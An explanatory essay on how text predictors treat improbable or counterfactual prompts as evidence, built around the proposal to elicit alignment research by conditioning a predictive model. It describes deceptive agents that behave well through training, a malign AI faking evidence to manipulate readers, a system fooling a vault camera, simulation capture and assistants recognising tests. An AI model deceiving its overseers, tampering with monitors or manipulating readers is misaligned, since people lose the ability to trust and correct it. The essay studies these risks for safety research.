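# What text predictors infer from improbable or counterfactual prompts

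## How a text predictor treats a prompt as evidence

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads, repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to what the writers wrote. A news report and a parody of one can open with the same sentence and then continue differently, so a good predictor has to use any clues in the opening about where the text came from.

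A text predictor treats a prompt, the text that a user supplies for it to continue, as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. This usually causes no trouble. For example, the model continues a prompt that looks like a recipe with more of the recipe. Problems arise when the prompt is improbable, such as a newspaper page dated years after the training data ends, or a paper announcing that somebody has solved AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what their makers intend). The user wants the model to predict text from a particular situation, the *intended world*. But if science fiction explains the prompt better, a good predictor will continue it as science fiction.

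This matters for a plan in AI safety to get useful research out of a text predictor by choosing its prompts well.

### Base models, assistants and cutoffs

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term *base model* for a language model that has gone through only this first phase of training, called pre-training. A base model continues documents rather than answering questions as such. The essay gives the example of a short office story, part prompt and part completion, in which David gives Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. Continuing the story well requires some representation of what Linda knows and what David wants.

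Most people have only used assistants, which developers make from a base model through *post-training* with example conversations and rewards for good replies. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI show this process clearly because the institute published every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), followed by two much smaller stages that complete the base model. The institute then made separate versions from that base, including one that writes out its reasoning before answering and one that replies directly.

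Ettinger and colleagues describe two details that complicate any test of "pure" prediction. The developers deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the later base-model data, so even this base model was trained on a good deal of text that no ordinary web page contains. Some developers also release no base model at all, as with Qwen 3 32B, a comparable open model, so researchers who want to study predictors often have to use assistants instead.

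Researchers disagree about how much difference post-training makes. A developer can get a crude assistant out of a base model just by giving it a transcript in which a helpful assistant talks to a user. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines the character whose lines the model is predicting, but they say they do not know how complete this account is.

Every model also has a *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or no text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists the cutoffs of 13 base models, which range from September 2020 for the Pythia models to December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B. The training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff may include many forecasts and novels about 2050, but nothing written in 2050.

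### What conditioning does

*Conditioning* means fixing some observation and asking how probable everything else is, given that observation. Take an invented collection of 10,000 web pages, of which 200 are jokes. A page drawn at random is a joke with probability 2 percent. Suppose that 50 of the pages carry the date April 1, and that 30 of those 50 are jokes. Then

P(joke | April 1) = P(joke and April 1) / P(April 1) = 0.003 / 0.005 = 0.6.

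Fixing the date has raised the probability from 2 percent to 60 percent. The pages themselves are the same, but the condition has removed 9,950 of them from consideration, and those that remain are unusual.

A prompt does the same to the texts that a model could be continuing. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each document as the product of a hidden variable, roughly the task or intent behind the writing. After "Albert Einstein was", the words "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all plausible. If the hidden task is to identify his profession, "physicist" dominates. Writing *s* for the hidden source of a text, the prediction is an average over sources:

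P(next text | prompt) = Σₛ P(next text | s, prompt) × P(s | prompt).

The first factor on the right describes how each source would continue the prompt. The second is the probability of each source given the prompt, which Bayes' rule determines from how common the source is and how likely it is to produce such a prompt. The prompter can usually ignore the second factor when the prompt is ordinary, but when the prompt is improbable, most of the probability may fall on a source the prompter never considered.

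### The world, the camera and the text

People write about what goes on around them, so a text depends on more than its author. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a capable predictor therefore needs to model the world as well as writers, in detail near the writer and more vaguely further away. They base their picture of such a predictor on a thought experiment about a diamond.

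*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault that holds a diamond, with a camera watching the room and an AI system running the building's defences. The system contains a predictor that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, models what will happen in the building, and outputs the video the camera will record. If the predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The image is the same in both cases, but the predictor's internal variables differ, because it has to represent the tampering to predict the image. Conditioning on the camera showing a diamond therefore gives a mixture of the two cases. More cameras would make the trick harder but wouldn't rule it out.

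Hubinger and colleagues use the word *camera* for the whole process that turns events in the world into a language model's training data. Something happens, somebody writes about it, the page goes online, a program collects it, a filter keeps or drops it, and more software splits what remains into tokens. The model has no access to anything that doesn't pass through this process. Video frames from the vault arrive in order, but a web page may come from any year, so the date of writing is another hidden variable the model has to estimate.

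On this view, prompting the model means asking what would follow if these words had come through the camera. The model has to infer which state of the world most probably produced the words, and the result can be hard to foresee. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning a model on their lead author, Evan Hubinger, moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may favour the explanation that he wanted to go home to his family. Given the same prompt, a model trained on enough text to infer that he grew up in the Bay Area may favour an earthquake as the explanation.

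An *observation conditional* is a condition on what a text or a sensor shows, not directly on what is true. Putting "researchers have solved alignment" at the top of a page establishes only that those words appeared there. Adding "this is not fiction" does not solve the problem, since a novelist could write that too. Developers could attach a web address and a date to every training document, then prompt with an address and date of their choice, which should narrow the possibilities considerably. But these labels are also observations, and somebody can fake them or get them wrong.

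### The proposal to use predictions of human work

Hubinger and colleagues propose having a strong text predictor predict the most useful things that *humans* would write, and then using the output. Their running example is AI safety research. A user could condition the model on a 2050 page of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on AI alignment, to read what the field has learned by then. The user could also condition it on a paper that gives a full solution to alignment. A third option is to condition it on a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the outcome a year later, which requires the model to fill in the year of work in between.

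They leave open whether such prompts should describe a real future or a *counterfactual present*, an altered version of the time of training in which the solution already exists. But they want the predicted authors to be people working without advanced AI. They aim only for human-level and slightly superhuman work, because the further a result lies beyond what people could produce, the less likely it is that people produced it.

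The alternative to this proposal is to build an agent, a system that selects actions to bring about some goal. One danger, shown by the vault example, is that a system searching for actions whose predicted video looks good may well settle on actions that fool the camera. Someone who only reads predictions is not running that search. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the predictor makes each output the best available prediction and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier. Such a predictor has no incentive to seize computers in order to predict better. They note an exception, which is that the predictor may be predicting an agent.

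Their main argument is that training is more likely to produce a deceptive agent when the intended goal is complicated. Such an agent has some unrelated long-term goal and could behave well all through training because good behaviour serves that goal, so training would have no easy way to remove it. "Satisfy human preferences" takes a lot of specifying, even for a system that already has an excellent model of the world, but "predict the next token" takes very little. An honest predictor therefore need not be more complicated for training to find than a deceptive agent. They discuss at length a weakness in this argument, which is that a predictor also needs some specification of its camera, so the comparison depends partly on how complicated that specification is.

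Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged that events had mostly supported this view. He put the chance that pre-training alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1 to 5 percent, down from 5 to 10 percent at the start of 2024. His largest worry was later training on long tasks that involve influencing the world. This is one researcher's estimate about a position he had argued for himself. It also does not address improbable prompts, because even a perfectly honest predictor can predict from the wrong source.

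### Rival readings of an unlikely prompt

A predictor could account for an improbable prompt in at least five ways:

- The text is a true report from the intended world, so that a page headed 2050 continues with what alignment researchers write in 2050.
- The text is fiction, satire or a joke; "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would, as Hubinger and colleagues remark, make a great title for an April Fools' post.
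- The text contains an error or a forgery, as when somebody changes a physics textbook to give space seven dimensions and the model carries on with the ordinary textbook.
- Somebody wrote the text as a prompt or a test for a language model, in which case the likeliest continuation of a long question may be more of the question.
- An AI wrote the text, which is the obvious explanation for an exceptionally strong chess game in 2022 and would have been a poor one in 1990.

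The proposal needs the model to read the prompt as a true report, but Hubinger and colleagues do not regard the other readings as equally serious problems. They expect extra context to resolve most confusion between fact and fiction. They also expect companies to have commercial reasons to fix a model that merely extends its prompt, since such a model is useless for almost any purpose. They expect the same for a variant in which the model treats the text as its own earlier output, so that whatever it writes next counts as a correct prediction.

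They call the possibility that an AI wrote the text a major challenge. If a brilliant alignment paper would most probably come from a powerful AI with bad aims, then a model that predicts the paper accurately will produce whatever that AI would want its readers to see. This output could be dangerous even if the predictor is neither malicious nor very capable, and even if its training data contains no such AI. The predictor only has to give some probability to one existing.

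### An empirical question

All of this describes what an ideal predictor would do, and whether real models work this way is an empirical question. Hubinger and colleagues list things a language model might be, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent, and then assume for their analysis that it is a predictor. Christiano and colleagues expected any real model to be messier than tidy inference over hidden variables. When a reader of the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' 2023 paper doubted the framing, a co-author replied that he did not expect a model to literally infer backward, and that the idea was a conceptual aid. A real model might ignore the date at the top of a page, or it might have learned only that pages with such dates tend to read like forecasts.

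The 2023 paper lists as an open problem whether models given future dates predict the future or just write fiction about it. The earliest evidence on such questions is individual samples from GPT-3-generation models given unlikely titles and dates. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, such as a date or a false premise, and compare the model's behavior. Other researchers measure internal states. For instance, van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the activity inside a model that links a year to the tense of the next verb. Some evidence also comes from deployed assistants that treat real current events as invented or real tasks as tests, but post-training has changed those systems so much that it is harder to tell how far their mistakes come from text prediction.

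## The theoretical case that unlikely text points to an unintended source

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each source that a text could have come from. For a source *s* and a text *t*,

P(s | t) ∝ P(s) × P(t | s).

The first factor, the *prior*, is how common the source is, and the second, the *likelihood*, is how often that source produces exactly this text. Dividing each source's product by the sum of all the products gives its probability, and these probabilities together form the *posterior* over sources.

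Because of that division, improbability that all the sources share cancels out. Almost any full page has a tiny probability under every source, including its real author, who could have chosen other words in every sentence. An improbable text becomes a problem when some unintended source, even a rare one, is much more likely to produce it than the intended source is.

David Hume made a similar comparison in 1748 about testimony to miracles. If somebody tells him that a dead man came back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken. He accepts the miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Hume can stop after rejecting the testimony, but a text predictor still has to continue the text, and if that text probably comes from a novel, the best prediction is more of the novel.

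### A worked example

Suppose a prompt consists of one headline announcing that researchers have solved AI alignment, and only three kinds of source could have produced it. The weights below are prior times likelihood, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Source | Weight of headline | Probability | Share with news address | Weight with address | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report | 10⁻⁹ | 0.5% | all | 10⁻⁹ | 9% |
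| Fiction | 10⁻⁷ | 49.8% | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9% |
| Prompt or test | 10⁻⁷ | 49.8% | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 90% |

With the headline alone, the probability of a true report is 10⁻⁹ / (2.01 × 10⁻⁷), or about 0.5 percent. The prompter then adds the web address of a well-known news site. Every true report in the example carries such an address, but few fictional stories do, so the address nearly rules out fiction. The probability of a true report rises to 10⁻⁹ / (1.11 × 10⁻⁸), or about 9 percent. The probability that the text is a prompt is about 90 percent, because people who write prompts can type a web address too. About nine in ten samples would therefore continue the text as a prompt.

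How much an added detail helps depends on how hard it would have been for the rival source to supply. Suppose the prompter adds a real journalist's byline, which again appears on all of the true reports. If only 1 in 10 of the remaining prompts from the rival source would carry it, the probability of a true report rises to roughly 50 percent. But somebody who fakes an address will probably fake a byline as well, and if 9 in 10 of those prompts have one, the probability only reaches about 10 percent.

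### Fiction and inconsistent details

Hubinger and colleagues suggest making a prompt less likely to be read as fiction by adding observations that rarely accompany a joke or a story. For an alignment textbook, the prompter could show the same page on several days, none of them April 1, along with detailed technical analysis on other sites and news coverage from reliable outlets. They also suggest cryptographically signed testimonials from alignment researchers.

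Their optimism about fiction depends partly on the model predicting a real future. If the model instead predicts a page that exists today but is dated 2030, they think it will very likely produce fiction.

Adding detail also creates more chances to get something wrong. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video that subtly violates the laws of physics, which a model might take for a scene from an animated film. A second AI system might produce more consistent material, but the predictor could recognise it as AI-generated and continue as that AI would. They suggest using the second system as a judge instead. For example, the prompter would condition on the judge reporting that a picture contains a dog, and the predictor would fill in the picture. The prompter then supplies no picture that could contain inconsistencies. The judge can still make mistakes, however, so its report is only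 evidence that the picture contains a dog.

### Recognising a prompt

The possibility that the model will treat the text as a prompt is harder to remove. A capable model has learned that people write counterfactual prompts, and its training data probably contains examples along with the outputs. If the text is unlikely enough, it is better explained as something written to get a prediction than as a record of something that happened. Fine-tuning the model on the desired condition doesn't avoid this problem, because the user still has to type a question at the end.

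One response is to make the prompt look like a real document. Hubinger and colleagues describe training a separate model to distinguish real documents from prompts, then using only the prompts it classifies as real. This works only if the separate model is at least as good as the predictor at spotting prompts. The prompter could also leave out anything that nobody can fake today, such as a complete camera frame from the future, and let the predictor average over what it might have shown. But the omissions could reveal that the text is a prompt, because the missing items would be just the ones that are hard to fake.

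Hubinger and colleagues doubt that hiding would work against a capable model, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Anybody can check proposed factors quickly by multiplying them, but finding the factors is far harder. A genuine page from a later decade might print them. Somebody faking that page today would have to omit the factors or make them up, and a predictor could catch made-up factors even if it couldn't find the real ones. The faker would also need to be sure that the page should contain nothing else that is easy to check but hard to produce, which Hubinger and colleagues call quite tricky.

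If hiding fails, the outcome depends on what a model does when it knows that it is reading a prompt. They describe two generalisations that training could produce:

- **Predicting under the condition.** The model recognises that somebody is asking it about X, and predicts what its camera would most likely show if X had really appeared there. Given the headline about alignment, it writes the news story.
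- **Predicting a longer prompt.** The model recognises the same thing, and predicts what the prompter would type next. Given the headline, it might add "Summarise this article in three sentences."

Ordinary training text gives little reason to prefer either rule. Every training document came through the camera, so continuing the document and predicting what the camera shows are the same task. The two rules can give different predictions only when somebody types in a text that never came through the camera. Hubinger and colleagues say the result depends on inductive biases, a training method's tendencies to settle on some rules that fit the data over others. They are quite uncertain about these biases but find the useful generalisation at least quite plausible.

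The outcome probably also depends on what the model has learned about its camera. A model with a *fixed, physical* camera predicts one particular process, such as a certain program collecting pages from certain websites between 2015 and 2022, while a model with an *open-ended* camera predicts any stream of data, anywhere, that matches the text so far.

A user's text box is such a stream. It matches the prompt very well, so for an open-ended predictor the most likely continuation is more of whatever the user is typing. A predictor tied to a fixed collection process doesn't cover the text box. Even if the model can identify the words as a user's, that doesn't change its prediction, because its task is to predict pages that the process would have collected. It predicts what would follow if a page with this headline had been among them.

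Even then, because people publish prompts, a model that faithfully predicts web text may assign the highest probability to the headline coming from an online collection of them. Developers could try to remove prompts from the training data, or prompters could add context that such a collection would lack. In the worked example, either step would lower the weight of 10⁻⁷ for prompts without changing the weight of the true report.

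The commercial pressure that Hubinger and colleagues count on should remove models that only extend their prompts. But customers would also be satisfied with a model that recognises the headline as fake and writes a believable news story anyway, so the pressure doesn't obviously favour real predictions from the intended world over invented stories. Deployed assistants show a related behaviour called evaluation awareness, in which they recognise their input as a test.

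### Text that an AI would be likelier to write

Hubinger and colleagues use their chess example to show how progress in AI changes what a prompt implies, since the same moves point to a person in 1990 and to a machine in 2022. The prior that any given page has an AI author rises as AI systems write more of the web, and the likelihood that an AI would write something brilliant rises as they improve. The second change matters most for outstanding work, which is what the prompter wants.

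They apply the same reasoning to a full solution to alignment that appears one year from now. People are unlikely to produce one that quickly, but a powerful AI with bad aims might publish something that looked like a solution in order to manipulate whoever reads the predictor's output. Both explanations are improbable, so the predictor has to compare how likely each one is. Any text that is more likely if such an AI exists than if it doesn't will raise the probability that the AI exists.

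Changing the date doesn't clearly help. Powerful AI systems are probably more common in the distant future, so a smaller surprise is enough to suggest that one of them wrote the text. They are rarer today, but a complete solution that suddenly exists today is a greater surprise. Adding context can't rule out an AI capable of faking all of it, so a condition stops being useful once it is less likely than the prior probability of such an AI.

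Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this that their own proposal, conditioning, would not lower the overall risk unless there is some way around the problem. If misaligned AI systems are unlikely to exist in the future, predicting that future is fairly safe, but the danger was small anyway. If they are likely to exist, the predictor is likely to imitate one.

The argument gives good reason to think that improbable text raises the probability of an unintended source, but it doesn't show by how much. An AI that wants to deceive people could write many things besides an alignment paper, so the probability that it would write this particular text may also be low. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a sufficiently capable AI would know what prompters look for and could arrange to supply it. The theory alone can't settle how much probability a trained model would give to such a scenario.

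### Simulations

A predictor might also infer that its training data came from a simulation, a problem Hubinger and colleagues call *anthropic capture*. It could then predict, for instance, that whoever runs the simulation is about to alter the world. A future AI might run many simulations of the predictor's situation to influence its predictions.

A model could conclude that its prompt comes from a simulation, whatever the prompt contains, if it considers simulations common enough to begin with. An unlikely prompt could also lead it to that conclusion. For example, a lucky result from a truly random number generator would be a remarkable coincidence in the real world, but the operator of a simulation could easily arrange one.

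Adding context does not help here, because anything that could appear in the world could also appear in a simulation of it. The prompter can keep the conditions as ordinary as possible, but then loses much of the ability to steer the prediction.

Tying the model's predictions to a fixed, physical camera would solve the problem, because a simulated camera is a different camera. An open-ended predictor isn't tied to one source, so it could also predict data from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable process that could have generated the data, including simulated worlds, and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

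Training might produce the fixed camera by default, because considering simulations doesn't improve predictions during training and a model may never devote capacity to it. But a model that learns a very general search over explanations will include simulations as a side effect. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this general search is the simplest way to model the camera, and that a fixed camera needs an additional restriction. The fixed camera, which is the kind that makes improbable prompts usable, may therefore be harder to obtain through training. They suggest collecting the data by as simple a procedure as possible, which would make the restriction easier to specify. They also think that being confident about which camera a model has learned would require tools for inspecting its internals.

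Their paper also raises the stranger possibility that the people *in* the prediction become suspicious. Suppose somebody runs a company by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that the questions are all about one company's daily decisions and conclude that he is in a simulation. It is unclear how he would react. A model could stop its characters from noticing, but this might make the prediction less accurate.

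### Whether networks perform this inference

Everything so far assumes that a trained network weighs sources roughly as Bayes' rule requires. This view usually starts from a theory of *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this ability as inference about a hidden concept that all the examples share.

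In their model, each document starts with a randomly drawn concept θ. A hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each one, then generates the words. A prompt strings together separate examples of one concept: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". After "German", a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation, not to Gandhi, so the prompt is improbable under the training distribution. GPT-3 still gives "Polish" the highest probability.

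The proof compares each wrong concept θ with the right one, θ\*. After *n* examples, the relative weight of the wrong concept is its relative prior times

exp(n × rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ\*)].

If the average log ratio rₙ settles below zero, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when each example reveals more about the concept than is obscured by the awkward transitions between examples.

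The theorem gives only limited support for using improbable prompts. It assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that the intended concept is one of those behind the training documents, and that the separators between examples are not much likelier under one concept than another. On the real web, lists of disconnected examples are normal in quizzes and published prompts, so the format itself favours those sources. The theorem also assumes that the examples come from the intended concept, whereas an invented headline comes from a prompter. With enough invented text, the same mathematics would lead an ideal predictor to identify the prompter as the source.

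Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the hidden-concept structure of the documents. Larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones, even when both predicted the training data equally well. A theory about the training distribution alone doesn't explain that difference.

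Others have developed the idea since. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several such accounts. In one, the bound on prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible sources and falls as the prompt gets longer. *Stories in Space* (2026) treats a model's reading of a story as a path through a space of beliefs about hidden concepts. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) warns that the original result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

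#### A test that large models failed

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the Bayesian view. They considered data whose order carries no information, such as the results of patients in a clinical trial. A Bayesian who has seen 50 patients makes some prediction about the next one. If she first imagines several more patients, drawn from her own predictions, her forecast should stay the same on average, because she has learned nothing. In symbols,

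P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k.

Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck and colleagues checked it in three synthetic experiments with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In some settings the property held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

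That conclusion is probably too strong for the present question. The test requires a model that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. But order matters when predicting web text, because most documents change as they go on, including columns of numbers that a person typed. A predictor of web text could therefore drift without breaking Bayes' rule. The result is still evidence against the idea that these models apply exact Bayesian statistics whenever someone gives them a statistical problem. It also suggests a practical worry that a model's own output may gradually change the basis for its predictions.

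#### Controlled tests in small networks

More recent experiments use tasks simple enough for researchers to calculate the correct posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, matched the exact posteriors to within a fraction of a bit on two such tasks. On one of the tasks, networks trained on 20-step sequences also worked on sequences of 30 and 50 steps, with errors that grew smoothly with length.

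The closest match to inferring a source is in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), where networks had to infer which class of rule had produced the data. In one task, a program chose with equal probability between a rotation, which shifts all 16 numbers by the same amount (wrapping around at the end), and an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. It then showed the network input-output pairs.

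The first pair doesn't help distinguish a rotation from an arbitrary mapping, because some rotation fits any single pair. If the mapping is a rotation, that pair determines the second output, while an arbitrary mapping could give any of the 15 unused numbers. If the second pair fits, the odds become 15 to 1 and the probability of a rotation is 93.8 percent. A third matching pair raises it to 99.5 percent.

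A network with 2.8 million parameters learned this well. Its implied probability for the class was off by 0.04 on average, and one contradictory pair was enough to make it abandon the rotation. The results changed when Dalal and colleagues altered the computation needed to tell the classes apart:

| Structured class | Tokens | Average error in class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ordinary numbers | 0.04 |
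| Rotation | new labels in every sequence | 0.92 |
| Rotation | unfamiliar but fixed labels | 0.002 |
| Mapping that undoes itself when applied twice | ordinary numbers | 0.004 |
| Mapping that undoes itself when applied twice | new labels in every sequence | 0.003 |
| Multiply, then add | ordinary numbers | 0.87 |

When the labels changed every time, the network failed to detect rotations even though each sequence began with a key to the new labels. Enlarging the network to 316 million parameters made almost no difference. Networks also failed on the "multiply, then add" rule, which needs only slightly more arithmetic than a rotation.

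These failures matter for the argument about hidden prompts because a predictor can only use evidence that it has learned to compute. A model can use the factors of RSA-2048 to expose a fake page, or a subtle violation of physics to expose a fake video, only if it multiplies the factors or detects the violation. Prompters may therefore be able to hide from a particular model even if they couldn't hide from an ideal one. Relying on this would be unwise as models improve, but the theoretical argument alone doesn't show that hiding fails today.

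Dalal and colleagues also tested five commercial models, all released before 2026, on the task with mappings that undo themselves. The models' probabilities moved in the right direction as evidence came in, but they were inaccurate. GPT-4o had the lowest average error in the class probability, at 0.18, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 0.50. Dalal and colleagues treat the size of the gap as only a rough indication, because they had to estimate these probabilities from limited outputs and compared the models with a network trained on exactly this task.

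GPT-4o was one of three models asked to reason step by step. It then gave the right answer 9 percent of the time, close to the 6.25 percent expected from guessing, although its direct next-word probabilities favoured the right answer 21.4 percent of the time. This result comes from one prompt template and a small sample. If it holds more generally, asking a model where a text came from may not reveal the source implied by its predictions.

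Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a more ordinary problem, in which a model recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user preferred, and repeats this for five rounds. The model should gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The unmodified Gemma 2 9B matched an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one third. Fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong about the user, raised agreement to 84 percent. Fine-tuning on the user's true choices raised it to only 69 percent.

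They then trained simple linear readouts to recover beliefs about the user from the network's internal activity. This worked in both fine-tuned models, and better in the one that had learned from the Bayesian assistant, but it didn't work in the original model. So pre-training hadn't given this model a general ability to do Bayesian inference that it could apply to flights.

These experiments suggest that networks approximate Bayesian inference when training has rewarded it and they can do the necessary computation. Identifying a document's genre, date and author should help with prediction on almost every page of a training set, so networks are much more likely to approximate Bayesian inference for this task than for inferring flight preferences. But an improbable prompt combines clues that rarely or never occur together in training. Training has therefore done little or nothing to correct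 the model's posterior for that combination, which makes the model's behaviour on such prompts the hardest to derive from the theory.

### The reply from loose heuristics

A sceptic could argue that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics, one triggered by a date and another by a headline, and that nothing in it represents the source of the text. Such a model would continue the text using whichever heuristics were triggered, without inferring that the text was fiction or a prompt.

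Hubinger and colleagues accept that some versions of the heuristic view are plausible, but point out that any version must allow for fairly complex mechanisms. For example, researchers have found induction heads inside language models, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Hubinger and colleagues set the heuristic view aside for models that can do other intellectual tasks at a human level, because they think predicting people well should require some real optimisation. This argument is about future systems and leaves open how current ones work.

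If the sceptic is right, prompters gain less than they might hope. A model that doesn't infer where a text came from won't conclude that an unlikely headline is fake, but it also won't work out what the world would be like if the headline were true. It may write a fluent story about solved alignment only because stories follow headlines. The proposal to use predictions of human research needs the model to infer hidden facts from the prompt, which such a model wouldn't do.

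The two views predict different behaviour. If a model weighs possible sources, its response to a news address should depend on how easily each rival source could have supplied that address. The address should then be much stronger evidence against fiction than against a prompt. A model with a fixed habit for news addresses would respond the same way whether the rival source was fiction or a prompt.

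## How much improbability a useful condition can carry

A prompter adds a condition to change what the model predicts. Without one, a model asked for alignment research will predict roughly what researchers publish today, which anybody can already read. To get something better, the prompter has to describe a situation in which research has gone unusually well. But the further a condition moves the predictions from their default, the less probable it was to begin with, and the model is more likely to explain an improbable condition in a way the prompter didn't intend. This limits how much a prompter can get from conditioning.

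### Measuring the shift in bits

For an ideal predictor the tradeoff is exact. Let P(w) be the probability that the model gives to a complete world *w*, including everything the camera records there. Let *c* be an event that happens in some worlds and not in others, such as the camera recording a certain headline. Conditioning on *c* removes the worlds without it and scales up the rest by the same factor:

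P(w | c) = P(w) / P(c) for every world in which *c* happens.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, and averages it over the new distribution. Here the ratio is 1/P(c) in every remaining world, so the average is easy to work out:

D = Σ P(w | c) × log₂ [P(w | c) / P(w)] = log₂ (1 / P(c)).

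A condition with probability one half shifts the distribution by one bit, and a one-in-a-million condition shifts it by about 20 bits. Rewording a condition can't produce a larger shift than its improbability allows. Much of the shift may also be useless. For example, learning the exact order of 20 coin flips also shifts the distribution by 20 bits but doesn't help alignment research.

Now suppose that some unintended cause could produce any observation at all. The usual example is a powerful AI that already exists in secret and fakes the evidence. Let *s* be the prior probability of this AI, and let *p* be the probability of *c* by ordinary routes, meaning its probability if there is no such AI. Then

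P(c) = s + (1 − s) × p ≥ s.

The condition can never be less probable than *s*, so the shift can never exceed log₂(1/s) bits. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the AI is responsible:

P(AI | c) = s / (s + (1 − s) × p).

With *s* = 0.001, the largest possible shift is just under 10 bits, and the results are as follows.

| Probability by ordinary routes | Total shift | Probability of the unintended cause |
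|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.5 bits | 9% |
| 0.001 | 9.0 bits | 50% |
| 0.000001 | just under 10 bits | 99.9% |

The one-in-a-million condition would have shifted the predictions by 20 bits without the AI. With the AI, it shifts them by only 10 bits, and nearly all of the probability goes to worlds the prompter didn't want.

The risk is already serious when a condition's probability is well above the floor. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading even one output predicted from a malign superintelligence is fatal. A prompter who accepts at most a 1 percent chance of that needs a condition with an ordinary probability of at least about 0.1, which limits the shift to about 3.3 bits.

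### How the argument developed in 2022

Most of this reasoning first appeared in forum posts in the months before the 2023 paper. *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022), by a co-author of that paper, assumed a predictor that stays accurate under any condition. In its most ambitious scenario, "Patient Research", humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2 percent of GDP on alignment. The ban lasts 2,000 years. Researchers then write a textbook with proofs, other people spend a century checking it, and the prompt ends where the textbook's contents would begin.

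In the comments, readers discussed adding a rule that nobody in this world may run simulations. One reader worried that if today's world rarely leads to such a strange future, a larger share of that future's probability may come from other pasts. For example, a deceptive AI may have taken over a few years ago and since arranged events so that people in our world will simulate it and copy its work. Jermyn replied that there was no obvious reason for a model trained on a huge amount of real data to assign this story a higher probability than one where humans just did something odd. In the notation above, they disagree about whether *s* is larger than *p*. A stable 2,000-year ban is so unlikely that *p* is probably tiny, which favours the reader's side even if *s* is small.

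*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) gave a more general account of such surprises. A predictor ranks worlds by how likely they are, not by how well they serve a goal. Given the condition that there are a lot of paperclips, it predicts a person buying them at a store rather than a machine turning everything into paperclips. This makes a predictor look safer than an optimiser, but it also means that the predictor will meet a condition in whatever way is most probable. Jose illustrated this with a time-travel device from a Harry Potter fan novel. A character arranges things so that the only consistent message from the future should be a correct password, but instead gets a note that reads "Do not mess with time". Jose also noted that each extra condition meant to exclude deceptive characters moves the predicted world further from the prior.

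*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (Jermyn, 2022) then dropped the assumption of a perfect predictor and looked for milder conditions. It started from the premise that a prompter can get a deceptive AI either by asking for a distant future in which somebody has built one or by asking for a world so unlikely that an AI is the best explanation for it.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) put numbers on the argument. If a condition has ordinary probability *x*, and a manipulative AI would bring it about for certain, then observing it multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1/x. From this they derive a rule for the least likely condition worth considering:

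x > (prior odds of a manipulative AI) × (odds of success with the best alternative plan).

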